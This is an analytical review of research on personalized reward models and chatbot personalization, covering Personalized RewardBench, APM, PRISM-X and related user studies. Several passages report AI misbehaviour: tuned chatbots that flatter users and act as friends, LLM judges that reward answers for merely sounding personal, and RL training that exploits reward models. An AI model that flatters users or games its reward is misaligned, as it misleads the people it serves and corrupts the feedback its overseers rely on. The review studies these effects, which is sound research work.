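Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, each within 100 words. For the correct answer, its prompt contained the question, the user's ten most relevant earlier posts, and the rubric as a list of things the user expected. For the rejected answer, the prompt presented the same rubric as a list of things the user did not expect and should not get. The correct answer recommends a "transparent but solution-oriented conversation" with the supervisor and a move toward a newer discipline that excites the student. The rejected answer recommends the same move and mentions the student's background in ethnomusicology, but does not mention talking to the supervisor.

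Ma and colleagues have a good reason for writing the rejected answers this way. Other benchmarks often take rejected answers from a weaker model or insert errors into them, so a reward model can pass by detecting poor quality. In Personalized RewardBench, the same model writes both answers using the same user history.

Five annotators then divided up the items and rated every answer from 1 to 5 for factual accuracy, relevance, helpfulness and fit with the rubric. When an annotator criticized an answer, Gemini used the criticism to rewrite it. Gemini revised 156 items in the first round and 26 in the second, and a final checker then approved them all. The correct answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 for fit with the rubric in the three subject categories, while the rejected answers averaged between 1.44 and 1.49.

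These ratings confirm that Gemini followed its two prompts. An annotator with the rubric can easily see that the second answer ignores the supervisor, but only the student could say which answer was more useful. PRISM-X showed that researchers can ask users to judge answers personalized to them, but they have to recruit those users first.

### Higher scores for general models

Ma and colleagues tested general reward models, chatbots acting as judges, and five methods for training personalized reward models. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of pairs ordered correctly.

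| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge | 72.36 | 75.94 | 75.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge | 67.28 | 70.68 | 73.56 |
| InternLM2 7B, general reward model | 65.97 | 71.69 | 74.95 |
| Skywork V2 8B, general reward model | 66.62 | 67.04 | 71.88 |
| VPL, personalized method | 58.27 | 67.31 | 67.01 |
| GPO, personalized method | 58.80 | 66.53 | 67.60 |
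| SynthesizeMe, personalized method | 59.97 | 58.34 | 62.35 |
| PAL, personalized method | 48.76 | 49.34 | 51.49 |

The often-quoted top score of 75.94 percent is Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on lifestyle questions. Its accuracy over all 2,830 items works out to about 74.8 percent. Gemini 3 Flash also wrote all the answers, which may have helped it tell the two kinds of answers apart.

The personalized methods mostly scored below the general models, but the main results don't show whether personalization was the cause. In those results, Ma and colleagues list the personalized models without a user profile. They also had to adapt the methods because each user in this benchmark has only one test question, while some of the methods normally learn from several past choices by the same person. The underlying language model also made a large difference. The personalized models in the table use Llama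 3.1 8B, and even a plain Bradley-Terry model scored only 58 to 61 percent with it. With the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the same method scored 69 to 71 percent, close to the general models.

In a separate set of results, where the personalized models did receive profile information, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the 8B model and fell by 1.3 points on the 3B model, averaged over five methods and three categories. The best fine-tuned model in every category was the 3B Bradley-Terry model without the added profile. This comparison may not isolate the effect of profile information because, according to the implementation notes, the "without profile" versions of Bradley-Terry and SynthesizeMe still received some profile-style context and lacked only a summary of the user's persona.

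### A test that leaves out the user

The default test withholds the user profile, so a model gives each answer the same score no matter who asked. An accuracy of 76 percent can then come only from the question and the answers. The result is a kind of pooled baseline that measures how accurate a model is using general judgment alone, without testing whether it adapts to a person.

Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores without a profile to an overlap between personal needs and general standards, such as clear structure and practical advice. In their example, the student asks whether to tell the supervisor and one answer doesn't address that, so a reward model can prefer the other answer without knowing anything about the student.

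Personalized RewardBench withholds the user's profile by default because most reward models were never trained with one. Adding a user's raw posting history to the prompt lowered the general models' accuracy, so leaving it out seemed fairer for comparing different families of models. That is reasonable for ranking general reward models, but it makes the benchmark's name misleading when someone quotes the default score.

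Supplying the profile would only partly solve the problem. Each question belongs to one user, so the benchmark has no pair of answers whose correct ranking differs between users. A model that ignored every profile could in principle score 100 percent. To rule this out, a benchmark builder could use the same question and the same two answers for two users with conflicting needs. A model that ignored the profiles would prefer the same answer for both users, so it would be right for one and wrong for the other and score exactly 50 percent.

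When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8 and 99.1 percent. They interpret the gap of more than 20 points as the truly personal part of the test, which current models fail to infer. But the rubric comes from the body of the post, and the model is normally given only the headline. The Indian parent's earlier posts may never have mentioned the closed daycare center, which the parent would tell the chatbot about in a real conversation. Some of the gap therefore comes from missing information about the current request, which knowing the user's lasting tastes would not supply. The near-perfect score is also unsurprising because Gemini wrote the answers from those same rubrics.

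### How much a user's history reveals

Salemi and Zamani provide better evidence on whether earlier posts help predict a rubric. They had three language models answer the questions with different information about the user. Another model then scored how well each answer covered each criterion and averaged the scores into a result between 0 and 1.

| Information about the user | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini |
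|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.416 | 0.468 |
| Another user's earlier posts | 0.281 | 0.347 | 0.374 |
| The user's own earlier posts | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.471 |
| The user's own earlier posts and a predicted rubric | 0.457 | 0.453 | 0.534 |

The user's own posts give GPT-4o mini an advantage of 0.097 over a stranger's posts, but only 0.003 over no posts at all. A stranger's history evidently distracts the model and makes its answers worse. Swapping in another user's information is a useful check on personalization, but it can therefore greatly exaggerate the personal gain unless the researcher also reports a result with no user information.

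The last row uses a planner, a model trained to predict the rubric from the question and the user's earlier posts. The planner's advantage is harder to interpret, because it can also learn what Gemini's rubrics usually contain for a given kind of question. The user's history does seem to help, since scores improved as the planner was given more earlier posts, from zero up to ten. Ma and colleagues tried a similar planner on their benchmark. It recovered the accuracy that general models had lost when given raw histories, and often raised them above their scores without a profile. They did not test a planner that saw only the question, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from personal information.

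### Whether the rejected answers are simply worse

Ma and colleagues describe the two answers in each pair as equally good in general and different only in how well they fit the user. The annotators' average ratings don't quite support this:

| Quality, rated from 1 to 5 | Correct answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
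| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Fit with the rubric | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The differences in general quality are small compared with the difference in fit, but they may be large enough to affect many pairs. In the society category, rejected answers averaged 4.30 for helpfulness, 0.70 below the maximum. If annotators gave whole-number ratings, each imperfect answer lost between one and four points, so between 17.5 and 70 percent of the rejected answers were imperfect, compared with at most 3 percent of the correct ones. A model that detected only these differences in helpfulness, and guessed when there was none, would score between 57 and 85 percent. Nearly all the general models' scores in that category fall within this range.

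The ratings may also understate how good the rejected answers are. Annotators rated all four qualities of each answer, so a low opinion of its fit could have lowered their rating of its helpfulness. The two seem hard to separate completely, because an answer that avoids what the user asked about is less helpful to that user, and often to anyone else who might ask the same question. A more realistic comparison would use two ordinary drafts that both try to help, since a developer's reward model has to choose between drafts like those.

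Ma and colleagues tested whether writing style alone could identify the correct answer. A classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", was right 61 to 65 percent of the time, and one based on features such as sentence length and punctuation did about as well. The researchers conclude that style can't account for the reward models' scores. Still, in at least some categories these classifiers got more than halfway from guessing to 75 percent, though they had been trained on other items from the benchmark and the general reward models had not. Rewording every answer changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, which is better evidence that they respond to content. But paraphrasing keeps the content the same, so it would not remove a difference in helpfulness.

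### Whether a good score leads to better answers

Ma and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how much it improves a chatbot. They used six general reward models in two ways. In best-of-16 sampling, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. In reinforcement learning, they used the reward model's scores to train the small model. They chose a language model with only half a billion parameters so that any improvement would come from the reward model. An LLM judge then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics.

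The ranking of reward models on the benchmark had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after reinforcement learning. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and averages 0 if they are unrelated. For an earlier benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

With only six models, these correlations are weak evidence. Six models in random order would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about 33 percent of the time and at least 0.37 about 25 percent of the time. Ma and colleagues respond that each accuracy score rests on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the ranking fairly stable, but that doesn't tell us whether additional models would fit the pattern. The least accurate of the six, InternLM2 1.8B, produced the second-best answers in both tests despite ordering only about 54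 percent of pairs correctly. Without it, the correlations would be 0.7 and 0.9, but there is no good reason to exclude it after seeing the results.

Personalized RewardBench did better on measures that emphasize the top of the ranking. The same reward model, InternLM2 7B, came first on the benchmark and in both tests. A random ordering would put that model first one time in six.

Even a strong correlation would not be independent evidence that users prefer the answers, because both measurements rely on the same rubrics. If a rubric omits something the user cares about a lot, such as a reassuring tone, neither the benchmark nor the judge that scores the final answers will measure it. The shared rubrics also favor Personalized RewardBench in the comparison with PersonalRewardBench, whose labels come from people's choices. Ma and colleagues argue for rubrics because a generic LLM judge, in their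 view, has no criteria for deciding what a particular user needs. Salemi and Zamani found some support for this. When annotators who had read the user's post compared two answers, rubric scores matched their preference in 73 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for a single overall score from the same kind of judge.

Ma and colleagues report a higher figure than that 73 percent. Their judge agreed with annotators on 97.5 percent of benchmark pairs, but agreement is easy on those pairs because one answer is written to cover the rubric and the other to avoid it. Salemi and Zamani used the same judge model on answers from two systems that were both designed to meet the user's needs, which is much closer to choosing among 16 drafts.

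Another problem with the reinforcement learning results is that Ma and colleagues removed the usual penalty that keeps a model from drifting far from its starting point. Training with two of the six reward models lowered the small model's average rubric score, and one brought its score in two categories below 0.01. The ranking may partly reflect which reward models are hardest to exploit, a useful property that has little to do with personalization. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) questions the wider assumption that a better personalized reward model yields better answers, and introduces Pref-LaMP, a benchmark based on users' own writing.

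*Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) uses LaMP-QA for all its experiments, so any systematic error in the rubrics would also affect conclusions about how to train personalized chatbots.

### Real, simulated and random preferences

Ryan and colleagues, who developed SynthesizeMe, instead treated real users' choices as correct when they built PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbot answers. They kept pairs on which LLM judges disagreed, which removed many of the easy pairs that let a pooled baseline score well. But judges may also disagree because two answers are about equally good, in which case the user's choice could be close to random. Ryan and colleagues suggest that future researchers collect feedback from users who keep returning to the same platform, which would make it easier to learn what each person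 likes.

Some benchmarks test whether a chatbot follows a preference it has been told about. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, which has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each. Ten of a user's preferences appear in a long conversation history, either as a direct statement or a hint, such as a complaint about a past experience. The other three follow from those ten. For example, a user who wants cruelty-free cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Guo and colleagues tried to exclude predictable preferences, such as a dislike of fast food, because a model could satisfy them by common sense.

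They still found a shortcut in their multiple-choice questions. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without remembering the user. Models did worse, relative to guessing, when they had to judge whether a single option was suitable. PrefEval, an earlier benchmark that Guo and colleagues extend, also tests preference following, but with standalone preferences instead of a full user history.

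A synthetic user's stated preferences are correct by definition. RealPref and PrefEval can therefore show whether a model retains and applies those preferences, but not whether a real person who stated the same preferences would like the result.

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, avoid statements altogether by assigning preferences at random. Each simulated user has a trait that shows in their messages, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table links traits to preferred answer styles. In one run of the test, enthusiastic users may prefer persuasive answers. In another, they may prefer answers that avoid persuasion. Formally,

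p = Ca

reward = p₁J₁ + p₂J₂ + … + p_M J_M

where a lists the user's traits, C is the random table, p gives the strength and direction of the user's preference for each of M styles, and J is a judge's score for how strongly the answer shows each style.

Every entry in C averages zero across runs, so an answer written without knowledge of the user has an expected reward of zero. Suppose a judge scores a generic answer 7 for persuasiveness. The user is equally likely to have a preference of +1 or −1, so the reward is equally likely to be +7 or −7. If the judge favors that kind of answer and gives it a 9, the reward is +9 or −9, which still averages zero. A model can earn a positive average reward only by learning the links in the current table and recognizing the new user's trait.

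This protects against a weakness that Spohn and colleagues demonstrated in LLM judges, which can reward answers for merely sounding personal. When they told a language model to act as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user, its average personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. This weakness could distort any benchmark that asks an LLM judge for a single overall rating.

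The best method in the main comparison trained a classifier to predict the user's preferred style from past messages, then told a chatbot to write in that style. With Qwen 3.5 27B and two past conversations, it beat the same chatbot without personalization in 64 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. Telling the chatbot the user's true preference raised this to 74 percent. With four past conversations, the classifier method reached 69 percent, so it was learning something from the user's history.

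The random table also has a drawback, which is that APM gives a chatbot no credit for knowing which preferences tend to go together in real life. For example, people who write short messages may well tend to like short answers, and a chatbot that assumed so could please many of them.

| Benchmark | Answer treated as correct | What a high score can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | The one written to cover the needs in a user's post | The model recognizes answers that cover those needs, with or without knowing the user |
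| PersonalRewardBench | The one a real user preferred | The model predicts people's choices on the kinds of pairs that passed the filters |
| PersonalLLM | The one that a simulated user's mix of reward models scores higher | A training method can recover tastes of that artificial kind |
| PrefEval and RealPref | One that follows a preference from the conversation | The model remembers and applies what a user told it |
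| APM | One in a style randomly linked to the user's traits | The model infers preferences from a user's history, without help from stereotypes or general quality |

PersonalRewardBench is the only one of these that tests predictions of real people's choices, though its scores still need a pooled baseline for comparison. APM's design includes a comparison with an unpersonalized model, but the tastes are artificial.

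Stack Exchange could supply some of the missing evidence about written needs. Users there can mark one reply to their question as accepted, so researchers could test how often that reply covers the rubric better than the others do. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, since people may accept the first reply that works. In *CoPA*, Su, Liu and colleagues look for cases in which an individual's choice overrides the community's consensus, and use them to derive six factors for evaluating personalized answers. These cases are especially informative because a model that predicts only what most people like would get them wrong.

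## PRISM-X and two smaller studies: users judge systems personalized to them

The people whose posts went into Personalized RewardBench never saw the answers written for them. This is common in research on personalization. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on the subject from a major 2025 language-technology conference. Eighteen used synthetic users, 17 used LLM judges, and only two included studies with real end users.

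*PRISM-X* is a large exception. In September 2025, 530 of PRISM's 1,500 participants came back to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. For each participant, the researchers had tuned one chatbot on that person's own ratings from 2023.

### Four chatbots, one of them tuned to each participant

All four chatbots were versions of Llama, a family of open language models from Meta:

- **The generic model** was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as Meta released it.
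- **The pooled model** was the same Llama with further training on all PRISM participants' ratings.
- **The individual model** trained on those ratings too, but also learned from who gave each one.
- **The prompted model** had no further training, but its instructions included a description of the participant. Half the participants got the 8-billion-parameter Llama and half got a 70-billion-parameter version.

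The tuned models have no separate reward model. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which treats the change in an answer's probability as its reward score:

r(x, y, u) = β log [π(y | x, u) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, π is the tuned model's probability of giving that answer to user u, and β is set to 0.5. If tuning makes an answer twice as likely for a user, its score is 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35. Training puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and raises the probability of the answers people preferred. The individual model therefore contains an implicit personalized reward model. The pooled model uses the same formula without u.

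The individual model represents each participant by ten weights, which combine ten shared blocks of numbers into one personal block. This block goes before the participant's prompt. Half of the training objective used the personal block and half used a generic one, so that the model would also work for new users.

Each participant completed four rounds: one for each of PRISM's three kinds of conversation and one for a new kind, about their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw the four answers side by side and picked the one they liked most. They talked with all four chatbots for at least two minutes, then ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription to each chatbot. The researchers shuffled the chatbots' positions and gave them new labels in every round.

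### Most of the gain came from everyone's ratings

| Chatbot | First choice after one answer | Rating compared with generic model | Average length of opening answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | 306 characters |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.33 | 355 characters |
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.78 | 355 characters |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.61 | 262 characters |

Pooled tuning raised the share of first choices by 6.5 percentage points, and individual tuning added another 3.3. Participants rated the individual model 1.46 points out of 100 above the pooled model and about four times as far above the generic one. The difference between the individual and pooled models was statistically significant in the ratings but not in the rankings. According to a statistical model fitted to the rankings, participants would rank the individual model above the pooled one 51 percent of the time and above the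 generic one 59 percent of the time.

The 1.46-point gap also depends on how the researchers handled technical failures. In 6.7 percent of conversations, participants saw an error message instead of an answer. A failed opening answer lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points, and the pooled model had the most failures. The main analysis corrects for these failures statistically. The gap shrinks to 0.9 points without the failed conversations, 0.7 without any round that contained a failure, and 0.4 without any participant who experienced one. The main estimate has a standard error of about 0.7, so gaps this small are hard to distinguish from zero.

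Even a reliable gap between the two models would not prove that personal information caused it, because the models were also trained differently. The experiment did not test the individual model with the generic block of numbers or with another participant's block.

The PRISM data would lead us to expect only a small gain from personalization, since Chen and colleagues found that six conversations reveal little about one person's tastes. PRISM-X suggests that the gain is also small because a question reveals something about the person asking it. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, the pooled model can learn this without any other information about the individual.

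Participants also picked the opening answer that felt most personalized to them, and in 79.4 percent of rounds it was the one they liked most. After the full conversations, they rated how likely each chatbot was to be personalized to their preferences. The pooled model scored 5.5 points higher than the generic one, though it had no information about the participants. The prompted model, which had such information, scored lowest. People's sense that an answer is personalized is evidently a poor guide to whether the system used personal information to write it.

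### The effect of longer answers

The odds that a participant picked an opening answer were 1.57 times as high for each additional 100 characters. The tuned models' opening answers were 49 characters longer than the generic model's, which by itself would multiply their odds by 1.57^0.49, or 1.25. The prompted model's were 44 characters shorter, which would multiply its odds by 0.82. Its observed odds ratio was 0.80, so length can account for nearly all of its disadvantage.

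The researchers repeated their main comparisons with length held constant. Each cell in the table gives the difference from the generic model before and after this adjustment:

| Measure | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of being the first choice | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.46 → 1.14 | 0.80 → 0.98 |
| Odds of ranking first after the conversation | 1.60 → 1.19 | 1.70 → 1.19 | 0.80 → 1.00 |
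| Rating points | +4.33 → +2.54 | +5.78 → +3.26 | −3.61 → −1.96 |

*PRISM-X* interprets the individual model's remaining lead over the generic one as a benefit of individual tuning beyond longer text. But the pooled model also kept a lead over the generic one. After the adjustment for length, the two tuned models were equally likely to rank first, and the rating gap between them fell from about 1.5 points to 0.7. The individual model kept its relative advantage over the pooled one only in the opening choices, because their opening answers were about equally long.

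The adjustment may remove too much from the later measures. People talk longer with a chatbot they like, so the length of a whole conversation partly depends on their preference. This problem can't affect the opening answers.

The tuned models probably learned to write longer answers from PRISM, where longer answers got higher ratings. The answers in this study were about as short as PRISM's, so this result doesn't show that people prefer long answers in general either.

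### Statements that lasted, and prompts that did not test them

At the end of the session, participants saw the instructions they had written in 2023 for an ideal AI. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92 percent) agreed or strongly agreed that the text still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used a chatbot daily had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4 to 2.1 percent.

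When invited to edit the text, 46.8 percent of participants did so, changing about 121 characters on average. Some softened a rule or made it depend on the task, while others only corrected the wording. The researchers also sorted the topics in the statements into 20 groups. Of these, only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2 to 49.8 percent of participants.

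The 92 percent may overstate how stable the preferences were, because it is easier to agree with your own words on a screen than to come up with them again. In a stricter test, people would write a new statement before seeing the old one. Stated preferences can also be stable without being predictive. The speed daters' ideals were fairly stable too, but did not predict whom they liked.

The prompted model's last place is not clear evidence that stated preferences are of little use to a chatbot, because no participant got a chatbot that had only their written statement. Half of the prompts contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment. The other half added the participant's written statement and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their past conversations and ratings. These fuller prompts did not score detectably better than the demographic ones (a difference of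 0.9 points, 95 percent interval −1.9 to 3.7).

The size of the model mattered more. Average ratings across the four topics, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates, were about 59 for the generic model, 58 for the prompted 8-billion-parameter model and 52 for the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. Most of the shortfall came from the larger model. Participants never saw an unprompted version of it, so its low score could come from the personal information, shorter answers or something else about the model.

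The researchers also caution that they did not optimize the prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading commercial models. A clean test would compare the same chatbot's answers when it is given no statement, the participant's own statement, or another participant's statement, and would keep the answers about the same length.

Participants liked the idea of a chatbot that learns from their statements. The researchers asked them how useful and comfortable each of six sources of personal information would be, and how much control it would leave them. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, written instructions scored 76, ratings of answers 73, chat history 64, demographics 61, psychological characteristics 50, and physical reactions such as facial expressions 36. This gives developers a reason to use statements even if another source predicts choices somewhat better.

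### Ratings, payments and behavior

Participants gave the same chatbot their highest rating and highest payment bid in 72.3 percent of cases, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance with four chatbots. Compared with the generic model, participants bid an average of $0.43 more a week for the individual model, $0.33 more for the pooled model and $0.22 less for the prompted model. The $0.10 gap between individual and pooled tuning was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

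The bids add less independent evidence than this agreement suggests. Participants gave both answers about the same conversations within a few minutes of each other, and someone who has just given a chatbot 80 points may feel that it should also get the highest bid. The researchers never sold any subscriptions, and people often overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. But if participants overstated their bids equally for all four chatbots, the same one would still come first.

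Behavior matched the explicit measures much less often, in about 30 to 39 percent of cases. The researchers recorded which chatbot each participant wrote to first after seeing the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. Participants chose the individual model first slightly more often than the generic model, and wrote slightly more to it. The pooled model had neither advantage over the generic model, although participants clearly rated it higher.

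These behaviors are weak evidence of preference because the instructions required participants to talk with all four chatbots. A participant might also write more to a chatbot that had misunderstood her, so the low agreement doesn't show that the ratings were wrong. But a developer who inferred each person's favorite from message counts would usually pick a chatbot other than the one that person rated highest.

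### Flattery and friendliness

To find out what else tuning had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score each chatbot's side of the conversation on several traits from 1 to 10. Flattery included excessive agreement and avoiding disagreement. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Both were higher in the tuned models, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations that had more of them:

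| Feature | Tuned models minus the other two | Rating points per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | 0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Length, in hundreds of characters | 2.97 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Flattery | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

On average, participants rated the two tuned models 6.9 points higher than the other two. If each feature caused the rating difference associated with it, the four together would explain about 6 of those points, with flattery and relationship-seeking accounting for 1.8. The real effects could be smaller, since a conversation that is going well may produce both warmer language and a higher rating. When a participant was more flattering, the tuned chatbot also tended to be more flattering in its reply, and vice versa.

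A high rating after a few minutes is therefore an incomplete measure of user benefit, especially since other research has linked flattering chatbots to later harm. The individual model had the highest average scores for both flattery and relationship-seeking, so personalization did not protect against either.

In their statements, some participants asked for honesty, or for an AI that doesn't pretend to be human. The researchers did not report whether these people rewarded flattery or friendliness less than others did. The data are public, so someone could check by letting the weight on each trait depend on the statement, as Chen and colleagues did with PRISM's sliders. This would test the statements more directly than the prompted model does.

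### GPT-4o in place of the participants

The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users. For each participant, they gave GPT-4o the person's demographics, written statement and description of their values, and told it to act as that person. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the chatbots.

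For the group as a whole, the simulated estimates of the chatbots' popularity closely matched the human results, with a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But these correlations are based on only four chatbots, and the version that read real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one. A developer who relied on it would have concluded that individual tuning made the chatbot slightly worse.

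Simulated users were much less accurate about individuals. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. A tau of 0.22 means about 61 percent of pairs were in the right order. The table converts each tau this way and adds a pooled baseline, calculated from the researchers' fitted ranking model, that gives every participant the same ranking (individual, pooled, generic, prompted).

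| Source of the predicted ranking | Favorite chatbot correct | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Same ranking for everyone | about 31% | about 59% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% | 79% |

The better version of GPT-4o beat the fixed ranking by about two points on pairs and nine points on favorites. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to testing whether stated preferences predict choices, because GPT-4o was prompted to rely especially on the participant's written statement. But we can't tell how much the statement helped, because GPT-4o never judged the same conversations without it. GPT-4o also had to work out from the text which chatbots were better in general, while the fixed ranking already includes that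 information.

Some of GPT-4o's errors were unrelated to the person and came from the order in which it read the chatbots. It ranked the first chatbot it read as the best 33.8 percent of the time and the last one 15.0 percent of the time, although it had been told not to let order influence it. In the version with its own conversations, these figures were 44.9 and 7.2 percent. Participants' top choices were spread much more evenly, at 23 to 29 percent per position. A tester could reduce this order effect by showing the conversations in several orders and averaging the results.

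Simulated users also held different conversations. They favored general policy questions such as universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. On the 10-point scale for how much users flattered the chatbot, simulated users averaged 3.41 and real ones 1.18. Simulated users often repeated phrases from their profiles, which could make a test of personalization too easy, because a chatbot that repeats the profile back may seem to understand the user. Giving GPT-4o the participant's real opening message did not make its rankings noticeably more accurate.

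The researchers used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with a fairly simple prompt. They point to newer simulators trained specifically to imitate people, which may do better. The team released the human and simulated data together, so any such simulator could be compared with the same 530 people.

### Annotators who judged for someone else

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used real conversations but did not ask the users for judgments. They took chat histories from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and had a language model list what each history revealed about the user. Three paid annotators then decided which of these attributes should affect the answer to a new question. Five language models wrote answers using the attributes that most annotators considered relevant.

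The annotators compared each personalized answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6 percent of cases, including ties, but the average rating of 3.18 slightly favored personalization. The answers by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while those by two open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, averaged below 3.

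The same five models also served as judges, and all of them were more enthusiastic than the annotators, with average ratings from 3.41 to 4.02. Their ratings had correlations of 0.11 to 0.38 with the annotators' average. That sounds poor, but the annotators also disagreed with each other, with an average correlation of 0.325. If a fourth annotator agreed with the other three to the same extent, their correlation with the average of those three would be about

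0.325 / √[(1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3] ≈ 0.44

The best LLM judges therefore ordered the answers almost as well as we would expect another person to, but they overestimated how much personalization helped. Llama 3.3 had both the highest correlation and the most inflated average. A tester who used it to choose between two personalized answers might do reasonably well, but would be misled about whether to personalize at all.

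Part of the problem is that models use too much personal information. For a given question, each annotator selected about 20 percent of the attributes as relevant, while the models selected 40 to 60 percent. One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about music theory. Some open models also gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned an attribute, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", but the annotators were almost indifferent to such mentions. A benchmark that rewards answers for using more of the profile could therefore favor answers that people like no better than the alternatives.

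The attributes were often wrong. The most common error was generalizing from too little evidence, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In a small trial, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect unsupported attributes and had the language model revise them, which raised the share that annotators accepted from 58 percent to over 90 percent. A reward model trained on the annotators' ratings of answers did less well, reaching a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings, although it had little training data.

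These results show how annotators think other people's personal information should affect an answer. The WildChat users might have liked some answers that the annotators found pointless, or disliked some that the annotators thought suited them well. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person an answer is for should ideally judge it.

### Researchers who judged reports written for them

Balepur and colleagues asked the users themselves. They built MyScholarQA, a system that searches scientific papers and writes a report to answer a researcher's question. It infers a profile from papers the user selects, then suggests ways to tailor the report, such as adding a section on a certain method. The user can edit both the profile and the suggestions before the system writes the report.

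In tests with synthetic users, LLM judges given a user's profile chose the system's personalized suggestions over generic ones in 91 to 95 percent of comparisons. In an early trial, five real users liked about 60 percent of each kind. Five people are too few for a precise estimate, but the system is designed to make suggestions that match the profile, and the judges' preference may mostly reflect that match.

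In the main study, 21 computer science researchers each spent 90 minutes using the system with their own papers and questions. They were satisfied with 73 percent of the profile statements, suggestions and tailored parts of the reports. From the rest, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common errors that their automatic tests had not measured. Profiles used the wrong terms for the person's field or applied something from one paper to all of their work. Suggestions were too narrow or strayed from the question. Reports were often too vague, used a format the person didn't want, or didn't follow part of a suggestion the person had approved.

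Balepur and colleagues then tested whether four LLM judges could predict these complaints. For each kind of error, they matched each output a user had disliked for that reason with two the same user had liked. A judge that always predicted "liked" would be right two thirds of the time. None of the four did significantly better than that, even though they were given six worked examples and the same background material as the user. Changing the number of examples or asking only whether the user would be satisfied did not help much.

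A judge with modest ability could have failed to reach significance on this test, because the users disliked about 280 outputs in all, spread over many kinds of error, and each comparison was therefore small. Accuracy also hides some useful information when one answer is twice as common as the other, since a judge might rank disliked outputs as riskier than liked ones but still predict "liked" for most of them. The result is good evidence against replacing the users with these judges, but weaker evidence that the judges have no information about what users want.

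The interviews also showed that users' choices can depend on how much they trust the system, not only on what they prefer. One participant avoided complex suggestions until the system had shown that it "understood the basics", and others rejected suggestions because they doubted that it could carry them out. A reward model trained on those choices would learn that these researchers prefer simple reports, even though some may have wanted complex ones from a system they trusted.

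## How repeatable people's choices between answers are

A benchmark built from choices avoids some of the problems with self-reports, but the choices need to be reasonably repeatable to serve as ground truth. If a user picks one answer on Monday and would pick the other on Thursday, Monday's label can make a model look wrong even though it represents her preferences well.

Few researchers have directly tested how consistently people repeat their choices between chatbot answers. A larger and older literature covers the related questions of whether people can explain their choices and whether they notice when someone changes them.

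### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain their choices using a theory about what makes people like things, much as an observer would. Their explanations will be accurate if the real cause was noticeable and is the kind of thing people expect to matter.

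In their best-known experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, nearly everyone denied that position had influenced them when asked directly.

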